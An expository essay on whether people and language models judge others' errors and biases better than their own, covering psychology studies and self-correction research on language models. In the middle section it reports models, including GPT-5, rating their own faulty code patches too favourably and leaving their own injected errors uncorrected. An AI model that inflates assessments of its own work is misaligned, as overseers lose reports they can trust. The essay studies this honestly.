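Not everybody can be less biased than average, so some of these people must be wrong, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether they are wrong about themselves or about others. Pronin's review has examples of both. Students who predicted contributions to a charity drive overestimated their own generosity but not their peers', which is a true third-person advantage. In another study, payment did not affect students' willingness to give blood, but they assumed it would matter to their peers, so they were right about themselves and too cynical about others.

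Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, trace the blind spot to the different evidence people use to judge themselves and others. Someone who wonders whether she is biased examines her own thoughts and motives. Most biases operate without awareness, so she finds no trace of one and concludes that she is fair. When she wonders about somebody else, she considers how that person behaves, or how people in general behave, where signs of bias are easier to see. Pronin calls excessive trust in one's own introspection the introspection illusion.

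Pronin reports that the blind spot persists even when people have detailed access to what others were thinking, so the inability to see others' thoughts does not fully explain it. Pronin's chapter *The Introspection Illusion* (2009) attributes it partly to people valuing their own introspections more, because these feel direct in a way that reports of other people's thoughts do not. Teaching participants how little introspection reveals about bias made the blind spot disappear.

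On this account, people can misjudge themselves even when their introspection is accurate. A doctor may be right that she had no conscious wish to please a drug company, but she is wrong to take this as proof that the gift had no effect.

### The 2022 tests

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation against two others in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. In two experiments, with 653 and 404 participants, people read descriptions of biases and rated themselves and the average respondent on a scale from 1 to 7. The blind spot appeared for every bias. On average, people rated themselves 4.20 and others 4.73 in the first experiment, and themselves 4.36 and others 4.84 in the second.

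The second experiment repeated Pronin and Kugler's question about method, asking participants how far they had tried to "get inside" the head of the person they were judging and how far they had considered the way people generally behave. Pronin and Kugler had found that people relied more on introspection for themselves and more on general behaviour for others. Mandel and colleagues found that participants relied more on general behaviour in both cases, although the difference was smaller when they judged themselves (4.67 against 4.38) than when they judged others (4.80 against 4.35). How much a person favoured introspection for herself explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot.

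These results weaken Pronin and Kugler's account, but to find out how people reached their judgments, both teams asked them. If people know as little about how they make judgments as the introspection illusion implies, their answers may be a poor guide to what they did.

Mandel and colleagues favor the explanation that the blind spot is largely a product of the questionnaire. Participants first read that people in general show a certain bias. When they are then asked about the average respondent, the natural answer is to repeat what they just read, but the statement doesn't commit them to any answer about themselves. If this is right, most people should rate others above the middle of the scale, and ratings of others should vary less than self-ratings. The researchers found both. In the first experiment, 74% rated others above the midpoint on average, while 50% rated themselves above it.

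However, ratings of an average person would probably vary less anyway, because individuals differ while everyone is rating the same average. Neither experiment varied what participants read beforehand, which would have been a more direct test. The original 2002 study of the blind spot provides better evidence. Its participants also rated one of their parents, and they thought the parent no more biased than themselves. If people saw bias clearly in everyone else, they should have seen it in their parents too, though affection may have made them generous.

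Mandel and colleagues also measured how biased their participants were. Participants who claimed to be much less prone than others to a particular bias generally showed no less of it. The exception was the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality influence the judgment of a person's other qualities. So people know little about how biased they are compared with others, but the blind spot is weak evidence for a third-person advantage, because no one has shown that people judge other individuals' biases accurately.

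### Personality, as judged by oneself and by friends

Measuring accuracy requires a standard other than people's opinions. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, had 165 participants rate their own personalities and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tests used as the standard. Participants took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion so observers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech to stern-faced experimenters on what they liked and disliked about their own bodies. Coders counted signs of anxiety in the recordings, such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

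Vazire summarises the results in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. Participants judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. The two groups did not differ in accuracy about assertiveness and talkativeness, although Vazire had expected friends to be better judges of such visible behaviour.

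Friends and relatives in Vazire's research rate people more favourably than those people rate themselves, so the friends' advantage did not come from harsher judgment. The people whom friends rated as most intelligent tended to score highest, whereas self-ratings of intelligence bore little relation to the scores, with some people overrating themselves and others underrating themselves. Friends were therefore better at ranking people, though not necessarily at knowing exactly how intelligent each person was. An average of several friends' ratings is also steadier than one person's self-rating, which favours friends when researchers pool the ratings. Pooling cannot explain why people judged their own anxiety better than their friends did.

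An earlier study, *Knowing Me, Knowing You* by Vazire and Mehl, checked ratings of people's behavior against recordings of their daily lives. For four days, participants wore a recorder that switched itself on at intervals. Participants and people close to them were about equally accurate overall, but participants knew better how much they argued, and the others knew better how often the participants attended class.

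Later work on abilities partly supports Vazire's pattern. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) tested 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds and collected ratings from them and their peers. Both the pupils and their peers judged the pupils' numerical intelligence and creativity with some accuracy, but only peers could judge the fourteen-year-olds' verbal intelligence. *Believing in one's abilities*, a review of this and related studies, reports that people usually know better than others how well they understand themselves and deal with other people. The creativity result differs from Vazire's, so friends do not have an advantage in judging every desirable trait.

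### Predicting what one will remember

Memory provides the clearest cases in which people judge themselves better than they judge others. A judgment of learning is a learner's estimate of how likely they are to remember something on a later test. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* (Wei, Soderstrom and Meade, 2025) reviews studies that compare such judgments about oneself and about another learner.

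Researchers have found that people judge both their own learning and other people's mostly by inference from cues. Some cues are available to everyone, such as how closely two words in a pair are related, how often the learner has studied them, and how long it will be until the test. Others come from the learner's own experience, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. People judging someone else's learning also use social cues that learners do not use for themselves, including whether they like the learner.

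When people have only the same cues for judging themselves and others, they make the same mistakes about both. They expect that they and others will remember larger print better, though print size has little effect on memory. In another experiment, learners predicted about the same score whether the test would come in ten minutes, a day or a week, and so did people predicting somebody else's score.

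Learners gain an advantage over observers once they have tried to recall something. In one study, the correlation between learners' predictions and what they later remembered rose from 0.38 to 0.90 if they waited a short time before predicting. The usual explanation is that the delay lets them test what they can still retrieve. In another study, learners and observers both made better predictions after being told how the learners had done on a first test. The learners still used the information better, probably because they also remembered what taking the test had been like. When people predicted whether others would recognise faces, with little information, they did no better than chance.

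Another person can sometimes predict a learner's performance as well as the learner can. In an experiment by Vesonder and Voss, learners repeatedly studied sentences, predicted which they would recall, and took a test. Listeners heard the learners' attempts at recall, while observers heard only noise. In the first round, the three groups predicted the learners' performance about equally well. In later rounds, listeners predicted it as well as the learners did, and both did better than the observers. In this experiment, the learners' advantage over the observers came entirely from evidence that other people could use too.

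People may also read the same cue differently for themselves and for others. When learners set their own pace, they took spending a long time on a word as a sign that it was hard and expected to forget it. When they watched a video of another student, they assumed that more time would help her remember. Participants who had studied the words themselves before watching the video also took the student's long study times as a sign of difficulty. Understanding oneself can therefore improve one's understanding of others, the reverse of a third-person advantage.

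Children are an exception. Several studies have found that children predict other children's performance more accurately than their own, because they judge others by past results and themselves partly by what they hope will happen.

### Guessing how sure somebody else is

If people used the same ability to monitor themselves and to read others, those good at one should tend to be good at the other. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested this with 113 participants, who first decided which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern and rated their confidence. They then watched another person or a robot make the same kind of choice and guessed how confident that agent was.

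Participants guessed that agents were more confident when they answered quickly or correctly, and that an easy problem made an agent more confident only if the agent got it right. People's confidence in their own decisions follows the same pattern. But participants whose own confidence best tracked their accuracy were no more discriminating about others' confidence (the correlation was −0.06). This fits poorly with the view Fleming developed with Nathaniel Daw that people judge their own decisions much as they judge another person's. With 113 participants, however, the result is compatible with a weak positive correlation of up to about 0.13. The researchers scored guesses by how much they varied with difficulty and accuracy, not by how close they came to the agent's actual confidence, so the experiment does not show whether people judge their own confidence or other people's better.

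Describing an agent as a computer or a person changed how confident participants thought it was. In a further experiment, with 56 people, the two agents' displays were identical, but participants rated the confidence of the one described as a computer algorithm at 57 out of 100 on average, and the one described as a person at 48. There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. In another experiment, participants gave higher ratings to agents they had previously seen perform well, even when the agents later performed equally. People's existing beliefs about an agent therefore affect how they interpret its behaviour, and the same could happen when they interpret their own.

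### Where the advantage appears and where it reverses

The evidence that healthy people judge others more accurately than themselves is strongest for the quality of arguments, future generosity and intelligence. People are better judges of their own anxiety, self-esteem and future recall, where much of the useful evidence comes from feelings or attempts at recall that others do not witness. Being able to see a behavior does not by itself make others better judges of it, since friends were no better than participants at judging how talkative the participants were. Where others do better, people usually also have a stake in the answer, because they have committed themselves to an argument or would like to be clever or generous.

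Many of Vazire's participants underrated their own intelligence, so having a stake in the answer does not simply make people flatter themselves. Nor does it explain why fourteen-year-olds could judge their numerical ability but not their verbal ability, since they presumably wanted to be good at both. Pupils may get clearer feedback in arithmetic, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. If so, they misjudge their verbal ability partly because they lack evidence, and better feedback should help.

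## Do language models correct others' errors better than their own?

Trouche and colleagues had to trick people into treating their own arguments as a stranger's, and about half of the participants said they had noticed. Changing the apparent author is easier with language models. A model generates each piece of its reply from the whole conversation so far, in which the chat software marks which turns belong to the user and which to the model. The model has no memory of writing a reply apart from the reply itself, so an experimenter can type a wrong answer into the model's turn and let the model continue from there.

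Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested models on injected errors, which the experimenter places in a text so that the same error can be attributed to different authors. In the simplest example, the user asks for the answer to 1 + 1, and the statement that the answer is 3 appears either later in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The model objected and gave the right answer when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the error when it was in the model's own reply.

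Tsui measured how often each model reached the right final answer in each version, and combined the two shares in one score:

> Blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

Suppose a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28.4% of the same errors in its own answer. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.284/0.8 = 0.645, or 64.5%. A model that corrects both equally often scores zero, and one that never corrects its own answer scores 100%. Tsui found an average of 64.5% across 14 openly available models. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before answering, and Tsui tested only models that lacked this feature or had it switched off.

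The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes before C, and 1,313 school-level word problems in which another model had planted a mistake in a worked solution. The remaining 448 problems are harder and contain errors that language models actually made. The table gives the average share of correct final answers across the 14 models. Its last column is for a variant in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own answer.

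| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own answer | Own answer, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected its own answer 97.6% of the time, while Qwen3-14B did so 0.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that Tsui tested separately, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message and 42.7% of those in its own answer.

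The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because a false statement in a user's message calls for a response, whereas a model that has already given an answer can stop there, since nobody has asked it to check. In other experiments, described below, models are asked to check in both cases, and there is still a gap.

### Errors that the models made themselves

The blind-spot score is relative, so a model that corrects few errors anywhere can still have a high score. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it corrected only 18.1% of the errors in the user's message and 2.0% of those in its own answer.

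This matters more for own-generated errors, which the tested model made itself. Tsui collected wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The formula is not useful here because the sample contains only errors that the model had failed to correct, so the share corrected in its own answer is always zero.

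At least 89% of these errors therefore went uncorrected even when presented as someone else's, most likely because the model lacked the knowledge to see them. A model that misreads a problem when answering it will usually misread it again when a user seems to have made the mistake. Presenting the error as someone else's may stop the model from being lenient towards its own answer, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Injected errors are different because experimenters can plant them in problems the model can solve. Most of the mistakes that people leave uncorrected may likewise be ones they lack the knowledge to see.

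Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum for the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. These figures may still overstate the benefit of changing the author, because a model that sees the error again also gets a second attempt at the problem. If it solves the problem some of the time, it could succeed on the retry no matter who appeared to have made the mistake.

The participants in Trouche's first experiment did far better than the models, rejecting 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers when they thought the arguments were a stranger's. But they also saw the right answer labelled as their own, and the models had no such help. The models were also given hard problems. In one of Tsui's two collections, leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised the catch rates from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%.

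Language models can repair some of their own errors. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small open models solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after each step. The analysis covered only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Of the attempts at these problems, 2,017 contained a reasoning error. At the step where the first error occurred, average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Theron then replaced the stated confidence at that step with 10% and let the model continue. Compared with a stated confidence of 95%, this raised the share of attempts that ended correctly by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points.

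The models could therefore fix some errors they had expressed no doubt about. However, when Theron inserted the same low confidence after a correct step, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 points. The inserted doubt seems to have made the models reconsider correct and incorrect steps alike, without helping them tell the two apart.

A model may also carry information about its errors that does not show in its answers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning was wrong. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The classifier reached 0.95, while one given only the text reached 0.59. The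 models' own confidence ratings hardly differed between wrong and correct reasoning, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5.

The classifier may partly be picking up how hard the problem is, because it already reached 0.79 at the first step of the reasoning, before many of the errors can have happened. If the signal instead meant that the model had detected a particular mistake, much of what looks like ignorance would be a failure to use information. Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal to repair the errors and could not.

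### Training, the word "Wait" and conversational role

Tsui traces the blind spot on injected errors to fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example conversations so that it behaves as an assistant. These examples mostly show finished, correct answers. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in five widely used collections of examples. More than half of the examples contained none, and about 95% contained at most one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

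To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical problems, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting itself. On the word problems, it corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own answers, up from 1.9%. But it corrected only 55.6% of the user's errors, down from 65.2%, which also lowers the measured blind spot. The blind spot on these problems fell from 97.1% to 34.7%, but would have fallen only to about 44% if the model had stayed as good at correcting the user.

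Adding the word "Wait" after the error did even more without any training, cutting the average blind spot by 89.3%. This is strong evidence that the models could correct most of the injected errors. But every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so a word that made models revise right and wrong answers alike would also do well on it. Theron's inserted doubts show that models can revise this way.

Tsui also compared two models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) when the same error appeared in the model's turn and in the user's. Averaging the difference over many examples gives a direction that encodes conversational role. Tsui then shifted the activations along this direction, towards the user's side, while each model processed an error in its own answer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random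 shift of the same size had no effect. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 19.0% to 31.4%. Both rates stayed far below those for errors in the user's message (65.2% and 89.5%), so this direction accounts for only part of the gap. "Wait" barely moves the activations along it, which suggests that the word works through a different mechanism.

Tsui claims an effect of conversational role but not of authorship. The experiment changes only the label that marks the speaker. Moving a sentence from the model's label to the user's also moves it into a different turn, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being the speaker from the effect of position in the conversation.

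### A mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from the way models generate text. A model carries an internal state, a long list of numbers, which each step updates. An error shifts this state slightly, and later steps may shrink the shift or enlarge it. Petrova and Vejsiu describe the effect of step *t* on a small shift by a matrix J<sub>t</sub> and multiply the matrices for all T steps:

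> F = J<sub>T</sub> … J<sub>2</sub> J<sub>1</sub>

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, any shift dies away as F is applied repeatedly. Their main theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They argue that in that case the shift persists and makes the wrong continuation look at least as likely as the right one, so the model cannot detect the error.

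They report values of ρ that fit this. Two models fine-tuned on examples had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. Two trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%.

The theory makes two ordinary technical assumptions, that each step has a bounded effect on the state and that F has a single largest eigenvalue. The proof adds a more doubtful one, that an error in the model's own answer is a disturbance of its internal state while an error from the user is a fixed piece of text. In Tsui's benchmark, both errors are fixed text supplied by the experimenter, and the model processes them in the same way. Nothing in F distinguishes them, so the theorem doesn't explain why the model would treat the same error differently in the two places.

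A second theorem states that a word like "Wait" triggers correction if the relative size of the shift it causes, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The proof derives that κ must be smaller than this threshold but then concludes that it must be larger. To account for Tsui's result, Petrova and Vejsiu take ρ to be 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, and put κ for "Wait" at 0.243. But their main theorem implies that a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. The measured link between ρ and the blind spot could still be real, but the models with high and low ρ also differ in how developers trained them, and Tsui's explanation from training data already covers that difference.

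### The model's own turn or the model's own work?

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tried to separate the effect of a text's speaker label from the effect of its position. They placed a wrong claim in a model's written reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim, labeled as a user's message, the output of a tool such as a calculator, or a record from the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to point out the error. The significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

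A second copy of the claim could help simply by drawing attention to it. To test this, Chen and colleagues put a copy in the same position but kept it inside the model's own reasoning. This added only 6.7 points, which could be chance, whereas the memory label had an effect of 46.7 points. In a related test on one model, setting the claim apart with plain brackets raised the rate at which the model flagged it from 16.7% to 33.3%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. The speaker's label therefore has an effect beyond those of position and emphasis, at least in that model.

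Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Models often avoided the error and reached the right answer without mentioning it, and relabelling the claim made little difference to how often their final answers were right. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches models to respond to incoming messages and so gives them little practice in rejecting their own reasoning.

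Models also judge their own finished work more leniently in some settings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had GPT-5 write patches, or code changes meant to fix a fault, and rate how likely each was to be correct. Running the software's tests showed which patches worked. When a patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated good patches from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when GPT-5 rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it.

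When a good patch and a bad one are picked at random, the ratings put them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in the new conversation, 11 in the same reply and 8 after a previous turn. Most of this decline in accuracy came from higher ratings for bad patches. Lack of knowledge cannot explain it, since the same model could tell the patches apart when they came in a user's message.

In a related test on insecure patches, Khullar and colleagues explicitly told models either that they had written the patch or that another model had. This typically changed ratings by no more than about half a point on a ten-point scale. If models were lenient because they believed the work was their own, telling them so should have had a larger effect. The leniency depends more on where the patch appears in the conversation than on who the model believes wrote it.

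A patch's place in the conversation is not enough to inflate its rating either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, as though they were its own earlier output, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. That comparison changes both the rater and the author, but across several pairs of models the inflated correctness ratings were also concentrated where a model rated its own patches. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way. A simpler possibility is that a model rates its own patch higher because the patch is the kind of text it would produce at that point in the conversation. This could happen without the model representing itself as the author.

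Stating who wrote something does make a difference in some tasks. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models answered questions and then read arguments against their answers. All seven changed their answers more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself than when the same argument was anonymous, by 7.1 points on average. It is unclear why the same kind of statement had so little effect on the ratings of patches, though weighing an argument against one's answer is a different task from scoring code.

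### Reasoning models and the newest systems

Most of the models with large blind spots don't reason at length before answering. Tsui found that reasoning models had small blind spots, and sometimes negative ones, meaning they corrected their own errors more often than the user's. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B corrected 91.6% of the word-problem errors in its own answers and 88.9% of those in the user's message. Chen and colleagues found little or no gain from relabelling in most of the reasoning models they tested, partly because those models already flagged many of the errors. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error, wherever it appeared. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models locate errors in written reasoning better than other models of similar or larger size.

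The results are less tidy when the error is inside the model's reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. On school-level problems, the R1 models corrected the mistake in their reasoning less than 6% of the time, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer even though the reasoning stayed wrong. Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of the mistakes, and from 81.9% on a harder set. Judging the R1 models by their written reasoning alone would therefore greatly understate how often they recovered.

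Phan and colleagues also looked at problems in which they had planted no errors. The models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of these problems, but most of the reasoning was correct, so they had few errors to recover from. Among the school-level problems on which the reasoning ended wrong, the models recovered in roughly 5% to 11%. This is close to the share of their own errors that Tsui's small models caught, although it excludes any mistakes that Phan's models fixed while still reasoning.

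*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction, because two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did. If the proposal is right, as models improve they will make fewer easy errors, and a larger proportion of the remaining errors will be ones they could not correct no matter who made them. GPT-5, a reasoning model, still rated its own bad patches too highly, so better reasoning does not guarantee fair self-assessment.

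No one appears to have directly repeated Tsui's experiment on the leading models of late 2026. One obstacle is that the developers of most closed models do not let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply. *SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator undermine a research recommendation, does include GPT-6 Astra. It let thirteen models review their first choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, and GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. No model reviewed the same choices under another author's name, so these figures do not show whether the models would have caught more errors if they had thought the choices were someone else's.

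Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, planted 150 errors in them, and asked the model to find the errors, either in the session in which it had produced the work or in a new one that contained only the work. The F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors that the model found with the share of its reports that were right, was 28.6% in the new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Song had excluded one of the three original-session runs because its records could not be trusted, and including it would have made the difference significant. The new session scored clearly higher only than a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

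In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) then gave the same work to models from other developers. GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two new-session reviews by Claude found 42.7%. One would expect this if each model has gaps in its knowledge that a new session cannot fill. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

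## Does the self-interpretation theory predict that others are judged better than oneself?

Carruthers' interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory does not predict that people judge others better than themselves. It holds that people know their own minds only by interpreting themselves, using the same method they use on others, and that they have more evidence in their own case. A patient who fails only when judging herself is awkward for the theory, because her failure suggests that self-knowledge has a system of its own.

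### One faculty, with more evidence about its owner

Carruthers holds that the mindreading faculty works only on information in sensory form that attention makes available to many parts of the brain at once. In Anna's own case, this includes her inner speech, mental images and feelings. Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, explains that Carruthers grants people direct access to these and denies it only for attitudes such as judgments, intentions and decisions.

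Peters gives the example of a smoker who silently says, "I'll stop smoking." The sentence will change nothing unless she has also decided to do what it says, so it is only evidence of a decision. The faculty interprets the sentence too quickly for her to notice.

A guess about oneself can feel like direct knowledge, as it does for some patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. In one such patient, Joe, the left hemisphere controlled speech. Michael Gazzaniga flashed an instruction to walk to Joe's right hemisphere, and Joe got up and left the testing van. When Gazzaniga asked why, Joe said he was going to get a Coke. Roche (2013), in the dissertation *Self-Knowledge – A Defense of an Extrospective Account*, adds that the experimenters sometimes reminded Joe that the operation could make his left hand act for reasons he couldn't state. He agreed, then went straight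 back to giving confident explanations. His case doesn't show that people with intact brains are always guessing.

Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, sets out six predictions that distinguish the theory from its rivals:

- People will not attribute an attitude to themselves without some sensory cue, such as a phrase of inner speech.
- Children who can attribute a mental state to others can attribute it to themselves, and children who cannot do one cannot do the other.
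- Damage that impairs self-knowledge also impairs knowledge of others, and the reverse, and both use the same brain areas.
- Without training, people monitor their own attitudes rather unreliably and control them mostly through behaviour, for example by rehearsing what they want to remember.
- Cues like those that mislead people about others mislead them about themselves.
- Animals that can attribute a mental state to others can attribute it to themselves, and the reverse.

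Four of these say that self-knowledge and knowledge of others go together, and none says that people judge others better.

The evidence for the predictions is uneven. Russell Hurlburt gave people beepers that sounded at unpredictable moments and asked them to describe what they had just been experiencing. Some reported thoughts without words or images, which should not happen if every self-attribution needs a sensory cue. Carruthers replies that there probably were cues, but people forgot them because they were brief or the beep drove them out. He may be right, but if he can always suppose a forgotten cue, hardly any report could count against the prediction.

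The evidence from children depends on the test. When researchers question them, children recognise their own false beliefs and other people's at about the same age, four. Carruthers also accepts that infants keep track of other people's false beliefs by about eighteen months, well before they know about their own. Taken at face value, this is a third-person advantage, which conflicts with his own prediction. But researchers have to infer what infants understand from their behaviour, and some attempts to repeat these experiments have failed.

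### Students who changed their reported opinion

In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers gives most weight to experiments in which people misreport thoughts they have only just had. His main example is research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own views. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. The experimenter reminds some students that they have already agreed to take part, so they feel they have little choice. Others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Both groups argue equally well. On a questionnaire afterwards, only the students who felt free say they oppose higher fees less strongly than before, or even support them.

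In further experiments, freely choosing to write the essay made students feel bad until they reported the milder opinion. When they were first asked how important the issue was, they called it unimportant, although they had rated it very important some weeks earlier, and then reported their old opposition unchanged. So they seem to give whichever answer first lets them feel better.

According to Carruthers, the student's mindreading faculty interprets her behaviour and concludes that she has freely done something bad, which makes her feel bad. When she answers the questionnaire, she tries out possible answers in her head and chooses the one that feels right, which is the one that makes the essay look less bad. She hears herself say that she does not much mind higher fees, and she feels better.

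This is hard to explain if she has direct access to her belief. The question should bring her real opinion to mind, and if she detected it while giving a different answer, she would know that she was lying, which ought to make her feel worse. Carruthers also thinks it unlikely that she changes her mind before choosing an answer, because students who are not asked for their opinion do not change it.

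She might instead change her mind while answering. Trying out answers until one feels right could be a way of forming an opinion, and her report would then be true when she gives it. Carruthers sees no plausible way for a question to create a new belief here, but his own account of how she chooses her answer comes close to describing one. Researchers could test this by asking the students again weeks later, in an unrelated survey. A student who had only misreported her opinion should return to her old answer, while one who had changed her mind should be more likely to keep the new one.

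Other experiments test more directly whether the same cues mislead people about themselves and about others. People who nod while listening to an unpersuasive message are more likely to think they agree with it, and an onlooker might well make the same mistake. In a study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had rejected as if it were their choice, and most explained why they had preferred it. An onlooker who had missed the switch would have explained the choice in the same way.

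One experiment that Carruthers relies on is weaker evidence than he suggests. Researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate the motor cortex, which controls movement, while people chose which index finger to lift. The stimulation influenced their choice, and according to Carruthers they claimed to have decided on the finger that moved. Peters points out that the published paper reports only that most participants did not notice any effect on their choices, not what they said about deciding. In a separate study, weak electrical stimulation of a nearby area gave patients an urge to move a particular body part. The magnetic pulses may also have produced a real urge, which the participants could then have reported correctly.

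### Why other people should not come out ahead

If people use one faculty to interpret themselves and others, and it uses the same evidence in the same way, it should make the same mistakes about both. But people also have evidence about themselves from their inner speech and imagery. Roche argues that reading oneself should therefore be at least as reliable as reading others, and probably more so, since people also observe far more of their own behaviour than of anyone else's. The memory studies that Wei and colleagues review fit this argument, since learners gained an advantage over observers by trying to recall the material.

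The theory therefore needs an additional premise to predict a third-person advantage. The premise might be that the private evidence is misleading, as Pronin thinks it is when people search their own thoughts for bias, or that people have a motive to misread themselves. The essay writer wants to feel better about what she did, whereas a friend who knew her opinion last month has no such motive and might report it more accurately. Carruthers says that his theory predicts the essay results only in combination with other psychological theories, including one about how feelings guide choices. He also proposes that the faculty contains two rules that make it less likely to check its conclusions about oneself.

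Each of these premises is also compatible with a rival theory. Someone with an inner monitor can still have a motive to give a flattering answer, or be too reassured when the monitor correctly detects no bad intention. So if healthy people judge others better than themselves, that does not by itself favour self-interpretation over direct access.

The experiments on misreporting also do not show that people know others' attitudes as well as their own, because most of them count only mistakes about oneself. A respondent to Carruthers' essay points out that traditional philosophers already accept that people make mistakes about themselves, and that the question is whether they make fewer about themselves than about others.

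### Patients who fail only on themselves

A dissociation occurs when damage impairs one ability and spares another, and neuropsychologists take it as a sign that the two depend on separate mechanisms. Nichols and Stich argue that people detect their own mental states with an inner monitor that is separate from the mechanisms for understanding other people. If so, either could fail while the other worked normally, and some people should lose track of their own mental states but still understand other people's.

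Nichols and Stich use the example of schizophrenia with passivity experiences, in which patients feel that something outside them controls their movements, puts thoughts into their minds or takes thoughts away. In the early 1990s, Christopher Frith proposed that these patients cannot detect their own intentions, so movements they started themselves seem to come from somewhere else. Nichols and Stich added that they understand other people normally, and concluded that the patients' inner monitor was broken.

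The claim that patients with passivity experiences understand others normally depends on very small samples. Roche reports that one of the relevant studies had seven such patients and another had one. Sprong and colleagues' 2007 meta-analysis, which covered all types of schizophrenia, found a large impairment in mindreading. If patients with passivity experiences share this impairment, they have trouble understanding other people's minds as well as their own, as the ISA theory predicts.

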